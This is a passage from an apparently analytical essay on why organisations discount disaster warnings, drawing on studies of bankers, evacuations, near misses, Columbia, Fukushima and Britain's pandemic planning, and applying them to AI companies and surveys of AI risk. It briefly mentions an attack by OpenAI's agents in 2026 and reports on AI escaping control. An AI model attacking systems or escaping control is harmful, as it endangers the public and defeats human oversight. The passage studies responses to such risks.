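If wishful thinking explains the low probability, people with nothing at stake should have taken a crash more seriously. The lawyers and analysts who bought fewer homes provide some support for this, but Cheng and colleagues observed only their purchases, not how likely they thought a crash was. Paulson and Burry are weaker evidence, because people remember the outsiders who bet correctly and forget those who lost money betting against housing too early. Academic economists also disagreed, which suggests that someone could make the mistake without a financial motive, perhaps by assuming that recent price rises would continue. There is therefore much stronger evidence that bankers discounted the danger than that they did so because they wanted it to be small.

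#### How close is the match to AI?

The bankers resemble AI executives more closely than the patients do, because they were professionals making decisions with large sums of money. Lehman's analysts described a disaster in writing and estimated its effects fairly accurately, but still recommended the investments. Their important mistake was underestimating the disaster's probability, which someone checking only whether the bank had studied the danger would have missed. A company could similarly publish a careful report on how an AI system might escape control and then treat the possibility as too remote to affect its plans.

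However, not all AI leaders publicly give catastrophe a low probability. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is well above Lehman's 5%. If he discounts the danger, he may do so in a less visible estimate, such as the chance that Anthropic's next model will cause a disaster or that its safety methods will fail. Such estimates are harder to check than Lehman's. More than a century of house prices showed that Lehman's forecasts were unusual, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI.

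Researchers cannot easily repeat the study of bankers' homes with AI executives. A banker who expected house prices to fall could save money by not buying a second home. An executive who expects AI to kill everyone cannot profit from being right, so researchers can learn little from her investments about whether she believes it.

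## How people respond to disaster warnings and near misses

Disaster researchers' evidence suggests that most people respond to danger fairly sensibly. Yet people usually cite floods, earthquakes and fires as examples of normalcy bias, in which people mistake a warning of disaster for a sign of ordinary conditions.

### Where the term comes from

People usually explain the first signs of danger in everyday terms, according to *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988), which summarised about three decades of field studies of disasters. Someone who hears a distant explosion thinks a truck has backfired, and someone who feels the house tremble blames heavy traffic. Other researchers had already named this tendency the normalcy bias. *Human Response to Disasters* (1985), which drew on surveys in four Japanese communities, also found it.

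These studies recorded how people interpreted the first signs. Those interpretations alone do not establish a bias, because most loud bangs have a harmless cause.

Quarantelli found that disbelief is typically only people's first response. If the signs persist and suggest that the danger is close and fairly certain, people try to confirm it, especially with family and friends. They do this even after an official warning, except in some places that floods or hurricanes hit repeatedly. Once they accept that they are in danger, most leave, usually with their families, though a few never do. He called passivity in the face of danger "very rare".

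Quarantelli found in his field studies that only a very small minority of people were briefly unsure what to do when disaster struck. Popular accounts that contradict this are much more dramatic. For example, the Japanese Red Cross Society claims in *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* that 70% to 80% of people are stunned when disaster strikes and only about 10% act properly at once.

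*Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for a different failing, the refusal to plan for a disaster that has never happened, as when a town that has controlled its minor floods builds on the flood plain. Quarantelli describes a similar neglect but explains it by the low probability of disasters and by people's belief that planning is the government's job. People who neglect to plan for a disaster may still flee at the first sign of one.

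The social psychologist Yamori (2009) argues in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* that normalcy bias emerges after the event, as people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong when they face an alert. If a woman ignores a tremor and a tsunami follows, her calm looks like a serious error, and nobody asks her about the earlier tremors she was right to ignore.

### Leaving the World Trade Center

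After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) conducted one of the most detailed evacuation studies. Its researchers telephoned 803 randomly selected survivors from the World Trade Center's two towers. A plane had hit the north tower at 8:46 a.m., and another hit the south tower 16 minutes later.

Most survivors in the north tower felt the building move, but only 41% initially thought their lives were in danger. Half of those on the lower and middle floors left their floor within three minutes, and half of those on the upper floors left within five. A few people took more than half an hour. Before leaving, survivors behaved much as Quarantelli would have expected.

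| Activity before leaving | North tower | South tower |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered belongings | 46% | 57% |
| Helped others | 30% | 34% |
| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Continued working | 3% | 6% |

One survivor in the north tower, who had watched documentaries about the building and felt safe, went back to the fax machine because some documents had not gone through. This is a good example of normalcy bias, but few people behaved this way.

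Looking for information slowed people down. It was one of the three best predictors of delay in the north tower, along with a person's floor and whether they had encountered signs such as smoke or damage. Of the 28% who looked for information, 43% could not find what they wanted. Staff in the lobby repeatedly ordered an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but nobody upstairs heard the orders because the crash had damaged the equipment.

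In the south tower, an official announcement at about 9:00 told people to return to their offices. Another, within a minute of the second crash, told them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. Even so, more than 90% of the survivors had started to leave before the plane hit. About three-quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor, the lowest floor the plane struck, had already got below the impact area.

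These figures probably understate hesitation, because NIST could interview only survivors. In the south tower, people on high floors who stayed at their desks for those 16 minutes were much more likely to die. Lower down, a short delay rarely mattered. Only 11 of the roughly 630 occupants who died in that tower had started below the 78th floor. Delay would have mattered much more if the towers had been fuller. NIST estimated that with 19,800 people in each, more than twice the actual number, about 14,000 would not have got out.

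### When checking makes sense

Suppose an office fire alarm is genuine one time in four, and a worker can look out of the window before deciding whether to leave. She has an 80% chance of seeing smoke if there is a fire, and a 5% chance of seeing something that looks like it if there isn't. Seeing smoke should raise her estimate of the chance of a fire from 25% to 84%, while a clear view should lower it to about 7%.

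Whether she should look first depends on how much she loses by leaving. Suppose being caught in a fire is a loss of 100. If leaving would spoil an important meeting, a loss of 10, she should leave whenever the chance of a fire is above 10%. Looking is then useful, because a clear view would put the chance at 7%, and she should stay. If leaving is a loss of only 1, she should leave at any chance above 1%. Looking then only delays her, because she should leave even if the view is clear.

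Seeking confirmation is therefore not a bias in itself. Someone would show bias if she saw smoke and decided it was steam, or if she immediately accepted one colleague's reassurance but demanded proof from another who was worried. Quarantelli does report some one-sidedness of this kind, writing that people seize on anything vague or inconsistent in a warning to interpret it as optimistically as possible, whereas a merely cautious person would sometimes take an unclear message as a reason to worry.

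### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of how people respond to warnings, because about 75% are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*). Heeding them also takes time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours, worth $2.7 billion, under warnings each year. Even a correct warning covers many homes that the tornado will miss, so a family that finishes dinner before going to the basement is not obviously irrational.

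In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado deaths and injuries in parts of the country with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other differences between tornadoes and places. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

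Simmons and Sutter found that tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while those with longer notice were followed by more deaths than no warning at all (cited in Black and Ashley, 2011). One possible reason is that people who see no tornado after 15 minutes assume the alarm was false and leave shelter.

Surveys have not consistently found people behaving this way. In four surveys in the southeastern United States, with 4,162 responses, Lim and colleagues found that neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people there took protective action. People overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely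 also notice more of the failures. But a similar survey by other researchers found that the actual rate does predict how people respond.

The casualty records measure a more important outcome than survey answers do, but they do not show whether the victims ignored a warning. If residents hardly notice the local false-alarm rate, it is unlikely to make them complacent, and some other difference between the places may explain part of the extra deaths. Officials who withhold a doubtful warning, fearing that a false alarm would lead people to ignore later ones, are therefore relying on mixed evidence.

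### Lucky escapes that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but, by luck, did not. It may look just like a false alarm to the people involved, since nothing terrible happened. *Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an American workplace health association, notes that safety professionals are nearly the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings.

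In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager had skipped some checks because time was short. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a fault appeared after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of its chance alignment with the sun. In a third, the same fault appeared, but the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed.

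Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the one whose mission went smoothly, and gave lower ratings to the manager whose mission failed, even though the manager had made the same decisions in every version. The fault in the lucky mission was even evidence against those decisions, since it showed that the checks had been worth doing. Both students and NASA staff made this mistake, although NASA had lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after foam had struck earlier flights without causing a disaster.

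Further experiments tested whether a near miss changes what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same figures on the chance of failure, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

Feeling safer after an escape is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks each storm's chance of wrecking a rover is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, so she puts the risk at 25%. If the rover survives three storms, the lower figure becomes more plausible and her estimate should fall to about 17%. But if she already knows the risk is 40%, she learns nothing about the fourth storm from surviving the first three. If the rover cracked a wheel in each storm, she may have reason to raise her estimate.

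#### How the description changes the response

Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found a similar effect with floods and hurricanes. People who had experienced a near miss were less likely to protect themselves, for instance by buying flood insurance or evacuating. This was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

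Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People took more risks when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

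After a storm brings down a large tree between two houses, one resident might hear that neither house was damaged, while another hears that the tree missed a child's bedroom by a metre. Both accounts are true, but the second makes it much harder to credit the sturdy roof for the lack of damage. AIHA describes these as "resilient" and "vulnerable" ways of seeing the same event. People may also lean towards one or the other by temperament, and *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* develops a questionnaire to measure this, using answers from 298 people.

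Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a storm or a mission, and people facing real evacuations do not always show the same complacency. In July 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how people responded when Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, and found no sign that the earlier escape had made them ignore the new warning. Dillon acknowledges this finding in *Close encounters*.

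#### After an enormous wave

Even a real catastrophe may not make people more careful. Before the magnitude 9 earthquake and enormous tsunami of March 2011, researchers in Japan had asked people how high a tsunami would have to be before they would evacuate. About a month after the disaster, Satoko Oki and the psychologist Kazuya Nakayachi put the questions to 1,036 people and compared their answers with those of 733 people surveyed earlier in the same prefectures. Oki expected the later group to be more willing to flee from smaller waves, according to Keio University's *Measuring the tremors of an earthquake-savvy public* (2016).

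After people heard about gigantic waves, the share who would flee from a 10-foot tsunami nearly halved, to 31%, CBS News reported. Yet a 6.5-foot wave can destroy a wooden house. The researchers attribute the change to anchoring, which means judging a number by comparison with another already in mind. To people who had just heard about much larger waves, 10 feet sounded small.

A forecast may also lead people to prepare for a catastrophe even if they have not experienced one before. In March 2012 the Japanese government published a new estimate in which the town of Kuroshio faced the country's largest expected tsunami. Nakano, Takahara and Miyamae analysed newspaper articles about the town and argue that such an extreme scenario can radically change local preparations, which they call the "Noah's Ark effect". Newspaper coverage is only indirect evidence of what residents did.

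### How far this applies to AI

A tornado forecaster finds out within hours whether a warning was right, and can calculate a false-alarm rate after a few hundred warnings. Nobody can do this for warnings that AI will cause a catastrophe, because there might be no more warnings after one proved correct. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. If the chance of catastrophe over a decade is 10% and the risk is steady, there is a 97% chance that the first three years will pass without one. Someone who initially thought this forecast and a forecast of no risk were equally likely to be right should, after those three years, lower her confidence in the first from 50% to about 49%. An executive who dismisses the warnings of 2023 because no catastrophe has happened since would be making a much larger adjustment.

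*Human Response to Disasters* found that people's response depends partly on whether they know the right action and expect it to be feasible. Office workers in a fire know to take the nearest stairs, but the head of an AI company has no equally clear option. Stopping alone may leave the danger in place, and rivals would have to agree to a joint stop. Some of what looks like disbelief could be uncertainty about what to do.

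Confirmation may also be harder to obtain. The worker at the window checks the alarm against something independent of her colleagues' opinions. An executive who asks other executives whether they are worried may learn mainly that they are still building, which the race would lead them to do even if they were terrified. Unlike the office worker, though, the executive can order tests, and waiting is harder to justify if she doesn't use the time to run them.

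The most important difference is that company leaders help create the hazard and profit from the product. A worker who mistakes smoke for steam gains nothing from the error. An executive who reads an alarming result as routine could be acting from normalcy bias or from a wish to protect the company, and observers cannot tell which from her calm.

The near-miss experiments apply to AI more directly than the evacuation studies do, since some participants were professionals judging a technical project under time pressure. They are also relevant because leaders have no AI catastrophe to learn from and must rely on smaller incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. A company could accurately report that such an attack ended without lasting harm, or it could explain which lucky circumstances prevented a worse outcome. The experiments suggest that the second account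 would make readers more cautious. The Japanese surveys raise a different worry, that an incident in which nobody died may seem minor to someone who has spent years talking about human extinction, but nobody has tested this on executives.

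## Inquiries into organisations that held a warning

Official inquiries can obtain internal papers and sworn testimony, so they can often establish what leaders knew about a danger and what they did next. Three organisations with unusually full records had a warning before a disaster: NASA before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) before the Fukushima nuclear accident, and the British government before Covid-19. Few of the leaders involved refused to look at bad news, although Bénabou treats cases of this kind as examples of collective denial.

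### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Some engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies three requests for images and eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

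| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, who led the film analysts, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale for images. |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at a NASA contractor, asked how to get images because his staff were worried. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a request to his engineering managers. |
| 22 January | Hale contacted the military. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. |
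| 24 January | The damage team reported no threat to the flight, but stressed its many uncertainties. A manager summarised the findings for Ham's team, which asked no technical questions. |
| 29 January | William Readdy, a senior official at headquarters, accepted an offer of military images, provided that taking them did not interfere with the mission. Nobody took any. |
| 1 February | Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. |

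Managers gave several reasons for not pursuing the images. According to a transcript of the 21 January meeting reproduced by Spaceflight Now, Ham said there was not much they could do about damage during the flight. She was more interested in whether NASA had been right to keep flying after earlier foam losses. If not, it would have to delay the next launch, due in about a month.

According to someone's notes, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it" and that the programme didn't want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt its experiments. Other managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that anyone had checked how good the images would be or how much they would cost. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security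 clearance to know what the military could photograph.

The engineers heard that they could have images only if they showed a "mandatory need". They didn't know what that meant, and they needed the images to prove that the damage was serious enough to justify taking them.

#### Did the managers avoid information?

The first condition for information avoidance is that people know the information is available. Ham knew that someone had asked the military for pictures, because she stopped the request. CBS News cited a newspaper report that she did not know of the scientists' three requests, and the board notes that she never asked the damage team whether it wanted images. She therefore knew that pictures were possible, but may not have known how much the engineers wanted them. According to CBS News, the board's chairman told senators it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites would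 have detected the damage.

The second condition is that the information is free, or that people would decline it even if it were. Ham's refusal does not meet this condition, because the images would have taken up time on the mission. Readdy's decision on 29 January comes closest to testing what happens when the information is free. He accepted, although he apparently thought the images were worth very little. Ham might have answered differently, but nothing in the record shows that she would have refused free images.

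Jon Harpold, the head of mission operations, came closest to saying that he would rather not know. In Borenstein (2013), *If space shuttle is doomed, do you tell the crew?*, Hale recalls Harpold telling him that if the heat shield was damaged, "it's probably better not to know". Harpold thought that nothing could be done and that the crew might prefer a happy flight and an unexpected death to waiting in orbit for the air to run out.

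This is almost exactly what the theory of dread predicts, but it is weak evidence about the decision. Harpold was asking a hypothetical question after managers had concluded that the shield was fine. Hale told the story publicly only ten years later, after Harpold had died. Hale also said that NASA would have tried everything to save the crew if it had understood the damage.

No one had tested the belief that nothing could be done. After the accident, NASA calculated that if it had confirmed the damage in the first week, it could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February. Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February. Hale thinks a rescue would probably have failed, but even a small chance of success gave the images some value. If there was a 1% chance of fatal damage, a 50% chance that images would show it, and a 20% chance that a rescue would succeed, then taking the pictures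 would have had a one in 1,000 chance of saving seven people, while briefly interrupting some experiments.

#### Why they were so confident

Foam had hit earlier shuttles that landed safely, and the near-miss experiments suggest that outcomes like these easily make people feel secure. Managers also quickly accepted reassurance from Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. But the foam had broken a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, and he was not an expert on those panels.

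Managers accepted Schomburg's opinion but demanded proof from the worried engineers. This looks like motivated discounting, and the coming launch is a possible motive. But the damage team also concluded that the flight was safe. Its software had predicted that the foam would penetrate the full depth of the tiles. The engineers dismissed this prediction, partly because the software usually overestimated damage, even though they were using it on a piece of foam about 400 times larger than those used to calibrate it. The engineers and managers thus both underestimated the danger, but the engineers still wanted to check.

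Some bad news never reached the managers. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal of images "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Another engineer, Robert Daugherty, simulated landings with two flat tyres and sent his worst results to fewer people than his favourable ones. The official minutes of the 24 January meeting left out the foam strike.

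### Fukushima and the 15.7-metre wave

At TEPCO, the bad news did reach a senior executive. The company had designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, and the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above the sea. In July 2002, a government earthquake research body concluded that a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where TEPCO had assumed none would occur.

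In spring 2008, after the regulator had ordered new safety checks, a company working for TEPCO used this evaluation to calculate that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses trial testimony and prosecutors' records to describe what followed. TEPCO's civil engineers began to plan a seawall and an offshore breakwater. On 31 July they met Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. He decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and to keep the old design height until it answered.

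Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, later testified that he "lost heart". One of his subordinates was fairly sure the study would confirm that a large tsunami could come, because he knew of no technical grounds for rejecting the government's evaluation. Their group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Another senior manager, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had thought protecting the plant against such a high wave was unrealistic, and admitted there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

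Muto met the engineers and asked for more information, so he did not strictly avoid the estimate. Okuyama accepts that managers may weigh engineers' advice against costs and other opinions, but argues that they must understand it first. The civil engineers seem to have had only two chances to discuss the tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to their superiors in the smoking room.

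The study then delayed other precautions. In July 2009, Sakai asked the manager in charge of earthquake-proofing equipment about protective measures. The manager asked whether Sakai could really take the problem to busy manufacturers when nobody had settled the height of the water. Sakai reluctantly agreed. His group's proposal for a team from several departments also failed.

TEPCO's published safety figures made the plant look much safer than its own tsunami estimates did. The company estimated that containment would fail at each of the four reactors on the lower ground little more than once in 100 million years, but it left earthquakes and tsunamis out of that calculation. Its engineers estimated that a wave of more than 10 metres would come once in tens of thousands of years, and some knew that such a wave would probably cut off the power needed to cool the reactors.

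On 3 March 2011, TEPCO staff asked the education ministry to change the wording of a draft government evaluation that mentioned huge tsunamis in the past. Eight days later, a tsunami flooded the plant. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the wording to be accurate, and that its precautions were appropriate given what scientists knew at the time.

#### Two plants that survived

Other operators on the same coast were better prepared. On 23 July 2008, a week before the meeting with Muto, Takao explained the tsunami estimates to staff from other nuclear operators, including the Japan Atomic Power Company. Between December 2008 and September 2009, that company spent 33 million yen (roughly $350,000) protecting buildings at its Tokai Daini plant against flooding. It also raised the wall protecting the plant's seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there, and although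 some water got in, the plant kept enough power to cool its reactor.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than the Fukushima plant. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it about 14.8 metres above the sea. The ground sank by about a metre during the earthquake and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, so the main site narrowly avoided flooding.

Tokai is a more useful comparison than Onagawa because its owner acted on much the same information at about the same time, without waiting for the study. Tohoku Electric chose Onagawa's height decades earlier, when caution was easier because the company did not have to pay for changes to a running plant or admit that the plant was unsafe.

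#### What the courts decided

Japanese judges disagreed about whether TEPCO's leaders should have foreseen the tsunami. In 2022, ruling on a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, probably the largest award in Japanese history according to Nuclear Engineering International. Todaii News reports that the court found the government's evaluation reasonably reliable scientifically and warned that demanding too much certainty about natural events would lead to inadequate precautions.

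In March 2025, however, the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of former executives in a separate criminal case, holding that the evaluation did not make them aware of a realistic possibility of a giant tsunami. On 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award and denied that the tsunami was predictable (RTHK, *US$92b Fukushima damages order overturned*, 2025). One plaintiff said she would take the case to the Supreme Court (Arab News Japan, 2025).

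Residents also sought compensation from the state and TEPCO. In *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), the Supreme Court of Japan ruled that the state did not have to pay compensation for failing to use its regulatory powers. In October 2026, the Sendai High Court again ordered TEPCO to pay, as Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports. That ruling is little evidence of what the executives knew, because Japanese law generally makes a nuclear operator pay for such damage even if it was not at fault.

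The judges' disagreement is some evidence that an executive could have honestly doubted the warning in 2008. Judges with no stake in TEPCO studied the evaluation, knew that a tsunami had since destroyed the plant, and still could not agree on whether the warning had been strong enough. But the courts were ruling on legal responsibility, which someone can escape despite having given bad news too little weight.

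### When asking for more study is a form of delay

Waiting for a study makes sense if the answer could change an expensive decision and the danger in the meantime is small. If TEPCO's study took three years and a wave of more than 10 metres came once in 30,000 years, the chance of a disaster during the study would be about one in 10,000. If a disaster cost 13.3 trillion yen, waiting would add an expected loss of about 1.3 billion yen.

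If a seawall would cost 50 billion yen and prevent the disaster, TEPCO should wait when the study has more than about a 3% chance of showing that the wall is unnecessary. Takao's subordinate was fairly sure that it would not, but a careful manager could still have thought the chance was above 3%. By this calculation, postponing the wall was not obviously unreasonable, though the figures leave out deaths and other harm that is difficult to price.

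Postponing the cheap measures is much harder to justify. Even at ten times what Tokai's owner paid, waterproofing would have cost 330 million yen. It would have been worth that if it cut the chance of a disaster by a quarter over those three years, and the protection would have lasted much longer. The strongest evidence against TEPCO is therefore that it took no temporary precautions while it waited.

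A request for study is more convincing if the person making it says in advance which result would change the plan and when that result is due. Muto's request partly meets this standard, since he asked an outside body and tied the design height to its answer. A request is less convincing if the people who know the subject best expect to learn nothing new from the study. It also matters who bears the risk of waiting. TEPCO saved money by putting off the work, while people living near the plant bore much of the danger.

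At NASA, it was the engineers who wanted more evidence and the managers who thought they had enough. In both organisations, worried people had to prove the danger was real before the managers would act. The board points out that NASA normally required engineers to prove a flight was safe.

An AI company that gets an alarming test result may have good reason to ask outsiders to repeat the test, since the first result could be a mistake. If it holds back the model until they finish, the delay hurts its business, so it has a reason to hurry the study. If it releases the model anyway, the public bears most of the risk and the company has much less reason to hurry.

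### Britain's pandemic exercise

In October 2016, the British government looked for weaknesses in its plans for a severe influenza pandemic by testing them in a three-day exercise called Cygnus, which involved about 950 people. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Their report made 22 detailed recommendations, but officials had completed only eight by June 2020, when Covid-19 had already killed tens of thousands of people in Britain.

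One reason officials neglected the Cygnus recommendations was Brexit. In 2018 and 2019, they gave priority to Operation Yellowhammer, which prepared for shortages of food, fuel and medicine in case Britain left the European Union without a deal, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Brexit had a date, whereas a pandemic might not come for decades. A general dislike of frightening scenarios does not explain the neglect very well, since officials were planning for another emergency at the time.

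The UK government's official inquiry into the pandemic published its first findings in Hallett (2024), *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the inquiry found that ministers received scientific advice that was too narrow and often accepted it without question. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express different opinions and that groupthink often undermined their work.

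Groupthink here means that members come to share concerns and reason about them in the same way. In Bénabou's model, by contrast, everyone sees the bad news and has a reason to deny it. British officials accepted that a pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people, but relied too heavily on a plan for influenza. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted this. Experts with similar training can make such a mistake without wanting good news, because they may all overlook the same possibility.

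A minister can read every paper and still not learn of an alternative that advisers didn't raise. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett therefore recommends bringing in outsiders to challenge accepted views. That would help with the narrow advice, but officials already had the Cygnus recommendations in writing and gave them a low priority. To address this, the inquiry proposed that governments publish their findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

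### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries usually follow disasters, which makes ignored warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose 1,000 organisations each receive a warning of a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, and half take effective precautions while the other half do nothing. About five of the 500 that do nothing will suffer a disaster, and five inquiries will find an ignored warning. Nobody investigates the other 495, which also did nothing, or counts the precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

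The five inquiries could not show that leaders who dislike bad news cause disasters, because they had no comparison group of leaders who avoided disaster. The Columbia board could at least compare the accident with earlier flights on which foam struck the shuttle without destroying it. The Tokai plant offers a similar comparison for Fukushima, but it is only one plant.

Hindsight also makes the right warning easy to find. An investigator who knows that foam destroyed Columbia can pick out the emails about foam, but managers during the mission were also dealing with a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. The 15.7-metre estimate was a good reason for precautions, but its accuracy was partly luck. A wave of roughly that height arrived, but the engineers had modelled an earthquake of about magnitude 8, and the one that struck was magnitude 9, which releases about 30 times as much energy.

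Witnesses also know the outcome when they testify. Takao testified in 2018, ten years after the meeting with Muto, and the store managers misremembered their rankings within about two months. Documents from the time are more reliable, but investigators do not always obtain or publish them. Prosecutors learned the details of TEPCO's 2008 decision in 2012 and 2013, but the public did not hear them until the trials that began in 2017. Okuyama notes that the earlier accident reports did not include these details.

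Occasionally, evidence of how an organisation handled a danger comes out before anyone is hurt. In September 2026, the president of Chubu Electric, another Japanese power company, announced that he and its chairperson would resign over manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*, 2026). Such cases are especially useful because investigators can examine what people did with the evidence without knowing whether the disaster will happen.

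## Surveys of what AI experts and developers believe

The typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. Many of these researchers work on AI every day, so their answers help test the simplest alternative to information avoidance, which is that people keep working on AI because they think the risk is low. Surveys have been much less useful for finding out whether anyone avoids the evidence.

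### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The survey had four versions of a question about extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and each respondent answered two. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The median among people in industry, who have more reason than academics to play down the danger, was also at least 5%.

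AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round, which dates from 2024. Alexander cited this survey against the marketing charge, and his figures imply a median of at least 10%.

It is unclear from these answers what people meant by 5%. AI Impacts discusses the worry that respondents who rarely think in probabilities write 5% for something they consider almost impossible, such as an event with a 0.01% chance of happening. Answers of 10% or more are harder to explain that way. A researcher may also sincerely believe in a 5% risk and keep working on AI because she thinks its benefits justify the risk.

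In a newer survey that asked about policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A researcher can hold that view and keep working if she thinks that stopping on her own would achieve nothing.

#### A panel on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts completed three rounds in late 2025.

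The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest figure reported for the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, the panel still put five risks above 10% and none below 5%.

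In this study, a catastrophe could be far smaller than extinction, such as an event causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The dollar threshold is only slightly higher than the damages a Tokyo court awarded against TEPCO's former executives. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe and think extinction very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

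The figures are also averages, so a few very worried people can raise them. If nine experts say 5% and one says 70%, the average is 11.5%.

The panel rated competition between developers among the most severe risks and put the chance that it causes a catastrophe at 16.6%. It held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), by the same group, compares the panel's ratings with what large companies disclose. But few of the panel's members decide whether a frontier company carries on, so their estimates cannot show what the people who make that decision believe.

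### Worried people who keep building

Some employees of frontier AI companies do not think the risk is low. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger of Anthropic, who gave a similar figure, can reasonably believe that his safety work reduces the danger, but an engineer who makes models more capable would find it harder to argue the same about their own work.

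*AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight. Because the signatories chose to take part, their number can't be used to estimate what share of the workforce agrees with them.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he claimed in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, they understate their worry in public, which is the opposite of what the marketing explanation predicts. But he is one former employee describing private conversations, and an anonymous survey of senior staff would be much better evidence.

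### Do unconcerned experts know the arguments?

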